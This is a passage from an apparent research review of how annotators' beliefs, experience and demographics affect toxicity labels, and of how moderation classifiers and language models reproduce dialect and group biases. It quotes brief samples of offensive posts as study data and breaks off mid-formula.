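In one example of excessive intensity, a writer argues against abortion after rape by asking whether people would cut off a broken arm because it reminded them of a fight. The writer puts "RAPE" in capitals, uses strings of exclamation marks and tells anyone who disagrees to see a psychiatrist.

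| Label | Arguments with at least one vote | All three annotators agreed | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate for any reason | 1,182 | 60% | 0.45 |
| Toxic emotions | 594 | 77% | 0.36 |
| Excessive intensity | 402 | 82% | 0.27 |
| Emotional deception | 427 | 82% | 0.36 |

The 82% agreement on excessive intensity comes almost entirely from arguments in which no annotator saw a problem. These make up 1,789 of the 2,191 arguments, which is already 82%. At least one annotator found the emotion excessive in the other 402 arguments, but all three did so in at most 18 of them, allowing for rounding. The annotators could usually agree that an emotion was acceptable but almost never that it was too strong.

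The final labels don't show this disagreement, because one vote was enough to label an argument inappropriate. Ziegenbein and colleagues chose this rule partly to accommodate minorities. The post mocking immigrants' speech would have been labelled inappropriate under this rule, even though three of the five annotators saw no harm in it. But the rule also lets the strictest annotator decide each case, and it protects a minority's view only if one of the annotators holds it.

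The corpus can't show whether groups differ. Its three annotators, two women and one man, were all native English speakers. The researchers chose them from eight freelancers because their judgements were closest to experts' judgements, which probably removed some disagreement. According to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), the corpus also doesn't link labels to individual annotators. Ziegenbein and colleagues did not test for group differences, but they suggest that age, gender, education and ethnicity may influence what people find appropriate, and expect the main differences to be between cultures with different styles of debate.

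Groups are likely to differ over acceptable emotion, because whether an emotion is too strong for an issue depends on how serious the issue seems. People who have experienced racism, for example, may find anger about it proportionate when others do not. Mastodon users have had a similar dispute over whether posts about racism need a content warning. Several studies have asked hundreds or thousands of people from different groups to rate the same posts for toxicity, but there is very little comparable research on misplaced emotion. Even newer work has few annotators. In *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* (2026), 11 men and 7 women judged whether the tone of spoken lines suited their context, which is too few people to compare men and women reliably.

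Classifiers may not learn to judge whether an emotion fits the occasion, even from labels meant to capture this. Ziegenbein and colleagues trained one classifier on arguments together with their discussion topics and another on the arguments alone. For excessive intensity, including the topic raised the F1 score only from 0.68 to 0.69. The researchers suggest that the topic may often be obvious from the argument itself. The classifiers may also have learned to recognise capitals and exclamation marks, regardless of topic.

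Later projects have extended the three annotators' judgements well beyond the original corpus. For *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024), researchers used classifiers trained on that corpus to label another 49,417 arguments, and 72% were labelled inappropriate. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a language model on the inappropriate arguments in this larger collection to edit what people write.

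## Is it group membership, or belief and experience?

When annotators rated the Los Angeles traffic stops for respect, their experience of policing or arrest predicted their ratings, but their race, gender and age did not. Race and gender may likewise affect toxicity ratings mainly because people of different races and genders tend to hold different beliefs and have different experiences. Some beliefs predict ratings much better than demographic traits do, but a few of them are so close to the rating itself that they explain little.

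### Beliefs about racism and free speech

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were. Five posts, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white", expressed prejudice against Black people. Five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords but attacked no social group. After rating the posts, participants filled in questionnaires about seven attitudes and reported their politics, gender and race.

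The table shows how strongly each attitude correlated with the ratings, from −1 to 1. A dash means that there was no significant correlation.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated offensive | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs (denying racial inequality or resenting minorities) | −0.51 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | – | – |
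| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |
| There is one correct way to use English | −0.15 | – | 0.11 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.08 (nearly significant) | 0.17 |

Going by squared correlations, participants' racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive they found the anti-Black posts, while whether they were Black or White accounts for only about 1%. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and White participants rated them 3.59. The 1% figure is low partly because just 13% of participants were Black. With equal numbers of Black and White participants, it would be about 2%.

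The result for racist beliefs is less informative than it seems, because several of the posts express the same opinions that the questionnaire measures. The writer of one post asks why there is no white history month. Someone who resents minorities may well agree with that post, and people rarely find their own opinions offensive. Support for free speech is a more useful predictor, because a person can defend someone's right to post a remark while still finding it offensive. Even so, people who placed more value on the freedom to say offensive things found the anti-Black posts less offensive.

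Conservatives were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing. An average over all 15 posts would have hidden much of this difference. The results were much weaker for posts in African American English, where racist beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Sap and colleagues had expected White participants to rate these posts as more toxic than Black participants did, but found no clear difference.

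In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six people rating each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, while race and gender had no significant effect. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, especially posts containing a form of the n-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed. People who valued the freedom to say offensive things also rated posts in African American English as more racist.

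### Attitudes to women

Research on sexism also finds that attitudes matter, but its results are less certain. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 American crowdworkers label tweets that mentioned one of seven authors, journalists and activists. In the first round, right-leaning workers labelled 42% of the tweets as misogynistic hate speech and left-leaning workers labelled 29%. Women labelled more tweets as hate speech than men did in that round, but the second round showed no clear gender difference.

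The political difference is the reverse of the one for anti-Black posts. Benevolent sexism, which treats women as people to cherish and protect but also keeps them in traditional roles, may help explain this. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism labelled more tweets as hate speech (a correlation of 0.48), while hostile sexism had little relationship with how many tweets they labelled this way (0.13). Carelessness may also have contributed, since workers who labelled more tweets as hate speech tended to score lower on conscientiousness.

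Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, separated attitudes that people often group together as right-wing. They had 43 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom relabel 1,600 posts from earlier datasets. Those who scored high on authoritarianism, which includes a strong attachment to tradition, were more likely than moderate scorers to call a post sexist. Those who scored high on support for social hierarchies, or on the belief that feminism has unfairly disadvantaged men, were less likely. Recording only whether an annotator is "conservative" would therefore combine attitudes that push the labels in opposite directions.

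The same study found no significant effect of gender, but this is weak evidence that gender doesn't matter. Men's odds of calling a post sexist were about three times women's. After a correction for multiple tests, the p-value for gender was 0.073, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off, while the p-values for the three attitudes were 0.039. With only 43 annotators, this difference is too small to show that attitudes matter and gender does not. The annotators also barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02).

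Paid annotators' labels may not always reflect their beliefs. Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other crowdworkers, several of whom favoured a narrow definition of hate speech because they valued free speech. But most put the task's instructions first, partly because a client could refuse to pay for work that broke them. One worker disagreed with some of the definitions but said "you follow the rules". Studies with strict instructions may therefore underestimate how much beliefs affect people's judgements outside paid work.

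### The ecological fallacy

Differences in belief can produce a gap between groups. Suppose 150 women and 150 men judge a joke about a female politician. Two thirds of the women and one third of the men believe that such jokes do real harm. Among people with this belief, 80% call the joke toxic, compared with 20% of everyone else. Gender has no other effect.

| | Believe such jokes do harm | Do not believe this | Call the joke toxic |
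|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100, of whom 80 call it toxic | 50, of whom 10 call it toxic | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Men | 50, of whom 40 call it toxic | 100, of whom 20 call it toxic | 60 of 150 (40%) |

The gap of 20 percentage points is larger than most group differences in studies of toxicity. But it would be an ecological fallacy to conclude from it that a particular woman finds the joke toxic, because 60 of the 150 women do not. If a researcher guessed that every woman would call the joke toxic and no man would, 180 of the 300 guesses would be right. Guessing from the belief instead would give 240 right answers, and also knowing each person's gender would not improve the prediction.

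### Predicting individual annotators

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group information improves predictions of individual ratings. They took 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the survey by Kumar and colleagues and trained three kinds of model:

- The baseline model had a separate final layer for each annotator, which learned from that person's own ratings.
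- The group model added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or all people aged 25 to 34.
- The control model had the same extra layers, but the researchers shuffled the annotators among the groups.

The control with shuffled groups is important because extra layers can improve a model even if the groups are meaningless. The team tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation separately, and none significantly improved the predictions. For women's ratings, the F1 score (out of 100) was 62.23 for the baseline, 62.25 for the model with real groups and 62.41 for the model with shuffled groups.

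Groups may still affect ratings. The models had already learned from about 17 ratings by each person, which could reveal much of what gender or age would have added. Similarly, in the joke example, gender adds nothing once the belief is known. The experiment did not test whether group information helps when a model has never seen a person's ratings. It also did not test combinations of traits, although the effect of being a man, for example, may depend on education.

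Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that such combinations do help. They used data from the same survey and gave their model each annotator's full profile, including political ideology and the importance of religion. The model had an F1 score of 0.645 out of 1, compared with 0.543 for a model with a separate layer for each annotator and 0.486 for one that used only the text and learned from majority labels.

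Much of this improvement depended on the language model that encoded the text. When Zhang and Çöltekin switched to RoBERTa, the text-only model's score rose to 0.613 while their model's stayed at 0.645. On a second dataset, about hate speech, the same switch cut their model's lead from 0.310 to 0.008. The full profile also includes ideology and religious importance, which are closer to beliefs than to demographic traits, so an improvement from using it would not show that demography alone was responsible.

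The full profile may also have helped the model recognise individuals. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the training and test comments separate, but many of the same annotators appeared in both sets. If only one annotator is a bisexual parent aged 55 to 64 with a doctorate, that combination identifies them. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in five other datasets. Age, gender, race and education improved predictions mainly for annotators with a unique combination of these traits, and barely improved them for people whose ratings the model had never seen.

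### One community, one slur, different judgements

If group membership determined how people read a post, members should agree most about words that target them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied how members interpret three slurs that some people in the targeted communities have reclaimed: the n-word, the b-word and an anti-gay slur they call the f-word. Black people, women and LGBTQIA+ people completed 21 annotation tasks, each covering 100 posts that contained one of the slurs. For each post, annotators answered seven questions, including whether the slur was derogatory, whom it targeted and whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech.

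Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the seven questions, was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Annotators agreed most about whether a slur was derogatory, but alpha on that question was still no higher than 0.33. They found it especially hard to say whether a use was reclaimed. When all the annotators of a post agreed on this question, they almost always thought the slur was not reclaimed.

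Alpha can be low even when each annotator follows a consistent rule. If four of six annotators reported every post and the other two reported none, alpha would be about −0.20. A similar split may explain why alpha was −0.06 when Black annotators decided whether to report posts with the n-word by authors who were not Black.

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest why members of a community might disagree. One trans person did not reclaim the f-word because they felt it belonged more to gay men who are not trans. Two people grew up hearing the b-word mostly used against women, then encountered reclaimed uses at college and on social media. Experience could also affect whether annotators understood a post. When two of them read a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment", one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

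This evidence can't show how much Black, LGBTQIA+ or female social media users in general disagree. The researchers recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work in or study artificial intelligence. Many annotators probably already knew about the problems of automated moderation. Only six to nine people annotated each slur. Some annotators had grown up outside the United States, so national differences may account for part of the disagreement. The annotators received no training and saw the posts without their authors' profiles or the surrounding conversation.

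The study also had no annotators from outside the communities, so it can't show whether members agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. In the earlier study of African American English by Dorn and colleagues, speakers of that variety agreed with each other about anger more than outsiders did. Belonging to a group may therefore help people recognise an emotion without leading them to agree on whether a slur is acceptable.

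### The missing author

Chance and colleagues asked annotators to judge each post twice, first assuming its author belonged to the targeted group and then assuming the author did not. They compared the share of annotators who wanted the post reported with Perspective API's score for attacks on identity. The table gives the average gap between that share and the score, where 0 is a perfect match.

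| Slur | If the author is an outsider | If the author belongs to the group |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| B-word | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| F-word | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Perspective scores only the text, so it gives a post the same score whether or not the author is Black. Its scores for posts with the n-word were all at least 0.40, and they were much closer to what Black annotators wanted when they assumed that the author was not Black. For a post that complained about a friend "doubling down" and used the slur casually, Perspective's score was 0.73 higher than the share of annotators who would report a Black author. A system that acted on these scores would probably remove many posts by Black users that other Black people find acceptable.

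The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only six annotators, so one person's answer moves the share by 17 percentage points, and because Perspective's scores were not designed to match the share of people who would report a post. But both columns compare the same scores with the same annotators' answers, so these problems are unlikely to explain the large difference for the n-word. Asking who wrote a post could help a moderator, but Chance and colleagues oppose software inferring authors' identities because this would support surveillance.

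### Attitudes to the comment itself

Maurer and colleagues tested which predictors of people's ratings in Kumar and colleagues' data would hold up with new people and new comments. They fitted the same kind of model to three separate subsets, which together covered about 16% of the data. Only whether people minded seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed mattered in all three. These answers largely repeat the rating, so they don't explain why one person minds a comment and another does not.

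Experience had some influence in combination with other traits. In at least two of the subsets, the link between people's ratings and their views on whether technology benefits society depended on whether they had been targeted by toxic comments. The same researchers split the annotators from Davani and colleagues' 21-country survey into two similar halves. Concern for care was the only characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves, although it explained little of the variation between individuals.

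Group membership also affected how people reacted to particular words. In the 21-country data, Maurer and colleagues found signs that women gave higher ratings than men to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. This difference could disappear in an average over thousands of comments, because few of them contain these words. However, about half of the effects they found in one half of the annotators did not appear in the other half, so any single link between a trait and a word may be due to chance. Some disagreement also fits no recorded trait, like the polarisation that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos could not attribute to any group.

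### Why group averages can still matter

A group average can be a poor guide to individuals and still affect which posts a platform removes. In the example of the joke, gender has no direct effect, and guessing a person's answer from their gender is wrong 40% of the time. But a majority of a random panel of five women would label the joke toxic about 68% of the time, compared with about 32% for five men. A company that hired only women would therefore usually remove the joke, while one that hired only men would usually leave it up.

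Group information is also more useful when nothing else is known about a person. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group traits can serve as base rates, or starting estimates that a model adjusts as it gets more data about someone. In the example, knowing a person's gender raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 60%. That is a poor basis for deciding what one user should see, but it could help a company choose a balanced pool of annotators.

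A group difference still matters when experience explains it. Suppose Black annotators find a post more threatening because more of them have received threats like it. A statistical model that includes past threats might then show no separate effect of race, because race affects the ratings through those threats. But a pool with few Black annotators would still have fewer people who recognise the threat.

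Jiang and colleagues connect this argument to standpoint theory, which holds that only people with relevant experience can recognise subtle abuse such as stereotypes and small everyday slights. The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim, because in Suvarna and colleagues' data, outsiders tended to miss harm in posts about Asian people but to see more harm than group members did in posts about several other groups. Including more members would therefore make moderation stricter in some cases and more lenient in others. The disagreement over reclaimed slurs also suggests that one or two members cannot represent a whole community.

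A company could instead recruit annotators by belief or experience, but it would find little guidance in existing data on how to do so. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 33 datasets reported annotators' ages and 33 reported their genders. Only three reported their political leanings, and seven reported previous experience with the subject, social media or online abuse. Researchers can use most of these datasets to compare women with men, but not to check whether a difference in belief or experience explains the gap.

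## Whose judgement do automated moderators reproduce?

Classifiers learn the labelling habits of the people who annotated their training data and can exaggerate them. The clearest example is that older classifiers flagged African American English far more often than other English. The bias in language models looks smaller and less consistent. Their ratings tend to agree slightly less with those of Black annotators than with those of White annotators, but agreement depends far more on how much people disagree about a post than on who is judging it.

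### How a dialect became a warning sign

In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though the two sentences mean the same in African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which reports this example, traced such errors to annotators.

Sap and colleagues examined two widely used Twitter datasets labelled by crowdworkers. The first has about 25,000 tweets, labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or neither. The second has about 100,000, labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or none of these. The researchers estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the first dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

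They then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its mistakes on African American English with those on "White-aligned" English, meaning wording typical of areas with many White residents.

| Mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset: wrongly predicted "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second dataset: wrongly predicted "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
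| Second dataset: wrongly predicted that no label applied | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The first two rows are false positive rates. The first classifier marked as offensive almost half of the tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had not labelled offensive. The last row shows the opposite error. The second classifier let through hateful, abusive or spam tweets far more often when they were in White-aligned English.

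Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the first classifier classified 94.3% of tweets in African American English correctly and only 87.5% of White-aligned ones. With such a high false positive rate, it could reach 94.3% only if crowdworkers had labelled at least 88% of the African American English tweets offensive. A classifier could therefore be accurate on these tweets by labelling nearly all of them offensive.

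These rates also depend on treating the crowdworkers' labels as correct. They show that the classifier went beyond the annotators' own tendency to label the dialect offensive. If the annotators had also wrongly labelled harmless tweets offensive, the classifier's agreement with them would appear in the table as correct.

The pattern also held in a collection of 56 million other tweets, where both classifiers applied their "offensive" or "abusive" label to African American English about twice as often as to White-aligned English. The gap was smaller when the researchers used users' self-reported race instead of guessing it from their wording. The first classifier then labelled about 20% of tweets by African American authors offensive, compared with 13.5% for White authors. Sap and colleagues assumed, without testing this, that tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than those in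 another.

### Words, sampling and annotators

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, reached similar results with simpler classifiers, which looked only at words and short phrases. They trained the classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including the two above, and compared how the classifiers labelled tweets by people whose wording was typical of Black or White users. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers applied a negative label such as "sexism" or "harassment" more often to the Black-aligned tweets. When trained on the first dataset described above, they labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets offensive and another 4.9% hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of White-aligned tweets.

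Those are flagging rates, not false positive rates, because nobody had checked which tweets were abusive. Some of the gap could come from real differences in what the two sets of tweets contained, so the team also compared tweets that shared a word. Among tweets with the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", the same classifier flagged over 99% as offensive or hateful in both sets. Dialect made little difference once the word was present, but the word was 15 times as common in Black-aligned tweets.

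But this word and the b-word together appeared in less than 4% of Black-aligned tweets, so they can explain at most about 3.5 of the 13.8 percentage points separating the two sets. Other words, or differences in content, must account for the rest.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the problem begins when researchers collect tweets, often by searching for words on a list of hate terms. Some of these words are common in casual African American English, so the search brought in many harmless tweets by its speakers. Annotators then labelled many of those tweets offensive, and the classifiers learned to associate the dialect's vocabulary with abuse.

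Choosing annotators for their political commitment didn't solve this. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the datasets, but the classifier trained on it still classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as White-aligned ones (2.3% compared with 1.2%).

### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether people judge a tweet differently when they know its dialect. Mechanical Turk workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect and were told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group were asked to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

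| Information given | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how often workers thought a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly reduced how often they were offended themselves.

The experiment shows that part of the bias comes from annotators not knowing who is speaking. It doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate, because it had no judgements from speakers of the dialect to compare them with. About 75% of the annotators were White, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. A classifier trained on the new labels would still have to classify most tweets without any information about their authors.

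Another approach changes the training rather than the labels. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, in which one part of a model learns to detect abuse while another learns to predict the dialect from the first part's internal data. The first part also learns to make those predictions fail, so it relies less on features of the dialect. This substantially lowered false positives for African American English with little loss of performance.

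### Newer models and other languages

Language models still treat dialects unequally, though there is less recent evidence about moderation itself. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that they preferred to continue a text in Standard American English even when the text began in African American English. Grammar such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly. This doesn't prove that the models would flag African American English as abusive. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), which is closer to moderation, found that adding a statement of the speaker's ethnicity, or features of their dialect, to a text could reverse four models' decisions about hate speech.

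A model can misclassify harmless uses of reclaimed slurs even if it handles other swearing correctly. In a 2021 test by Röttger and colleagues, four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless posts containing reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless posts containing profanity. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

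Three researchers tested five open moderation systems, ranging from a list of keywords to two recent multilingual language models, in eleven languages. They gave each system hateful posts and similar-looking harmless ones, then measured how often it scored a hateful post higher than a harmless one. They compared this with how accurately individual native speakers classified the same posts. The systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language combinations. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Two of the researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that sells safety technology, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing tools fall short.

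Sabadin and colleagues also found that counting only false positives can be misleading. A system that cannot process a language and flags nothing written in it produces no false positives for that language's speakers, but it also removes none of the abuse aimed at them. In the study, a language that a system handled worst could look the most fairly treated when only false positives were counted. A fair comparison between groups therefore needs to count both the harmless posts a system flags and the harmful ones it misses.

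### Correlating a model with each group

The studies so far measure whose posts a system flags. Another approach compares a system's judgements with those of different groups of readers. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked 484 volunteers from around the world whether 300 texts were hate speech. The texts came from Dynahate, an existing hate speech dataset. The volunteers were unpaid but could see how their answers compared with those of other people and AI systems.

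For each text, the researchers averaged each group's answers, counting "hate speech" as 1, "not sure" as 0 and "not hate speech" as −1. They then correlated each group's averages with each model's outputs across the texts. The table gives these correlations for Perspective, GPT-4, the commercial detector Rewire and the research classifier HateRoBERTa.

| Group | Perspective | Rewire | HateRoBERTa | GPT-4 |
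|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Asian | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Black | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Latino | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Native English speakers | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Other native languages | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align mainly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. Dynahate's original labels fit this pattern, with a correlation of 0.69 with White volunteers' average ratings and 0.56 with Black volunteers'. The dataset's annotators had been mostly young, White and British. Rewire also fits the pattern. But White people had the lowest correlation with Perspective of any ethnic group, and GPT-4's results for White, Asian and Black people were almost identical. Correlations usually differed more between tools than between groups. However, non-binary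 people had lower correlations than men or women for all four tools.

The comparison is complicated because White volunteers supplied 1,831 ratings, or about six per text, while Black volunteers supplied 287, or slightly less than one per text. The Black "average" was therefore often one person's rating. As in POPQUORN, this could lower the correlation even if the two groups held the same views.

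Correlation also doesn't measure strictness. If a tool scored every post 0.3 higher than a group would, its scores could still correlate perfectly with the group's. But at the same threshold, it would remove many posts that the group wanted to keep.

### Agreement with the people a post is about

A more direct test is whether a system makes the same decision as the people a post is about. Suvarna and colleagues tested ten existing systems on 669 posts from ModelCitizens, using the ingroup's ratings as the correct answers. They also reported accuracy on the posts to which GPT-4o had added a conversation.

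| System | All test posts | Posts with a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.6% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 63.6% | 61.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% | Not listed |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 64.2% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 trained on ingroup labels | 75.2% | 74.5% |

The first three systems are dedicated moderation tools and averaged 63.6%, the same as OpenAI's tool. In the paper, existing tools averaged 59.6% on posts with a conversation.

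About 40% of the posts in ModelCitizens are toxic, so a program that called every post harmless would be right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than Perspective. No system could reach 100%, because the ingroup labels are themselves noisy. If each annotator mislabelled one post in five at random, a model that knew every true answer would match the majority of a panel of three only about 90% of the time. The majority of outgroup annotators matched the ingroup on 72.5% of posts in the full dataset, so the best existing systems agreed with the ingroup nearly as often as human outsiders did.

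Training on the dataset helped much more than the choice of annotators did. Before training, the Llama model had an accuracy of 64.3%. The researchers trained three versions on the same posts but with different labels:

- With outgroup labels, accuracy rose to 72.3%.
- With a majority vote of both groups, it rose to 74.9%.
- With ingroup labels, it rose to 75.2%.

Outgroup labels therefore produced eight of the eleven points of improvement, probably because the model learned what these posts and this rating task were like. Ingroup labels did better than the majority vote by 0.3 points, or two posts out of 669, and better than outgroup labels by about 19 posts. Either difference could be chance. The experiment is good evidence for training on relevant examples, but weak evidence that ingroup members need to label them.

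Some of the improvement carried over to three other datasets, where the trained model had an average F1 score of 68.0 out of 100, compared with 64.7 for the untrained version. The existing systems tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree with ingroup annotators more often.

### Which biases hold across datasets?

Studies of a single dataset have produced conflicting claims about which group language models agree with most. Alipour, Sen and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets with about 220,000 human ratings (*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, 2024). They gave the models the same questions as the annotators and did not ask the models to imagine being a particular kind of person.

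Most differences changed direction between datasets. Both models were closer to women's ratings in four datasets and to men's in the fifth. The only consistent difference was between Black and White annotators. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o mini's ratings and each group's average.

| Dataset | White annotators | Black annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 |
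| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Even this gap became less certain when the researchers used each group's majority label instead of its average. On the Annotators with Attitudes data, Gemini's correlation was 0.85 with Black annotators' majority labels and 0.84 with White annotators' labels.

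Nearly all of the gap in the table could be noise from having fewer ratings by Black annotators. A typical POPQUORN comment had about six ratings from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. If both groups held identical views, and the reliability of one rating were 0.29 (POPQUORN's Krippendorff's alpha), the smaller number of ratings would by itself lower the correlation from 0.67 to about 0.43. The actual figure was 0.42.

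Alipour and colleagues also ran a regression that avoids this problem by comparing the models with individual ratings instead of group averages. The models exactly matched a human's rating about 60% of the time. The regression implies that if they matched 60% of White annotators' ratings, they would match about 58% of Black annotators' ratings and 56% of Asian annotators'. These differences were statistically significant, but they are less certain than they appear because the regression treated ratings by the same person as independent.

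The researchers then added three possible confounders, which are other factors that might produce an apparent group bias:

- **Difficulty:** how widely people's ratings of a text varied.
- **Sensitivity:** how strictly an annotator rated a text compared with the others who rated it.
- **Agreement:** how close an annotator was to the average of their own group.

A model with only gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of how well a model fits the data) of 0.015. Adding the confounders and the rating itself raised it to 0.213. The gap between Black and White annotators grew slightly with these additions, to about three percentage points. This suggests a small real difference that the confounders don't explain.

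The researchers calculated the confounders from the same ratings they were trying to explain, so the higher pseudo-R² doesn't mean that the confounders are deeper causes than demography. If five people split three to two over a post, a model that gives one answer can match at most three of them, whereas it could match all five if they agreed. Disagreement between people, whatever its cause, therefore lowers the maximum agreement a model can reach with them. Some of the disagreement counted as "difficulty" could even come from differences between groups.

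The same problem affects *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, which found even less sign of demographic bias. It compared three language models with human annotators on two toxicity tasks, one offensiveness task and one politeness task. Each model labelled every text with three differently worded prompts. How much the human annotators disagreed with each other was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator. The choice of model also mattered, and so did the prompt, though less.

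Gender, race and education made little difference. The probability of a model agreeing with a given group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference. The favoured group also changed with the dataset. The models agreed more often with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more often with non-White annotators on the NLPositionality texts. On those same texts, Alipour and colleagues found a much higher correlation with White annotators' averages than with Black annotators'. This contrast may come from the two studies' different wording of the task, but it also fits the idea that comparing group averages exaggerates the gap.

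The paper concludes that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers use language models to label data. That is reasonable for overall agreement with broad groups on these English datasets, but less so for specific communities, because the study put everyone who was not White into one category. Opposite biases on different kinds of posts, such as slurs and threats, could also cancel out in the overall figure.

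### From a test to a platform

These tests can show that a model has a bias, but not how many people's posts a platform wrongly removes. Researchers tend to choose contested texts, on which any system makes more mistakes than it would on ordinary posts. They also test a model by itself, while a platform decides which posts to run through the model, where to set the threshold and whether a person reviews the result.

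Human review can reduce the number of mistakes without distributing them more fairly. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in African American English and 2% of other harmless posts. If reviewers restore 90% of the wrongly flagged posts in each group, the platform wrongly removes only 0.5% and 0.2%, but harmless posts in African American English are still two and a half times as likely to be removed. If the reviewers misread the dialect as the crowdworkers did and restore only 70% of its wrongly flagged posts, the platform removes 1.5% of harmless posts in the dialect, seven and a half times the rate for other harmless posts.

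Outside researchers can rarely calculate such figures, because they usually cannot see the posts a platform removed or the scores behind its decisions. A platform could calculate them by asking several members of each affected group to judge a random sample of posts, including those it left up.

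## Can a model predict how a particular group or person would judge?

A large platform cannot ask members of every affected group about every post, so researchers train models to predict what those people would say. A person's earlier ratings help these models most. Traits such as age, race and gender are weak predictors of one person's judgement, though they may help a model estimate a group's average. Telling a language model to answer as a member of a group can move its answers further from what that group thinks.

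### One output for each annotator

The most direct design gives every annotator a separate output. Take the five people who judged the post mocking immigrants' speech. A shared part of the model turns the post into a list of numbers. Five small output layers then read that list, and each estimates the probability that one particular annotator would call the post toxic. During training, the program compares each output only with that annotator's own labels:

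loss = Σ ℓ(*y*ᵢⱼ, *p*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ))

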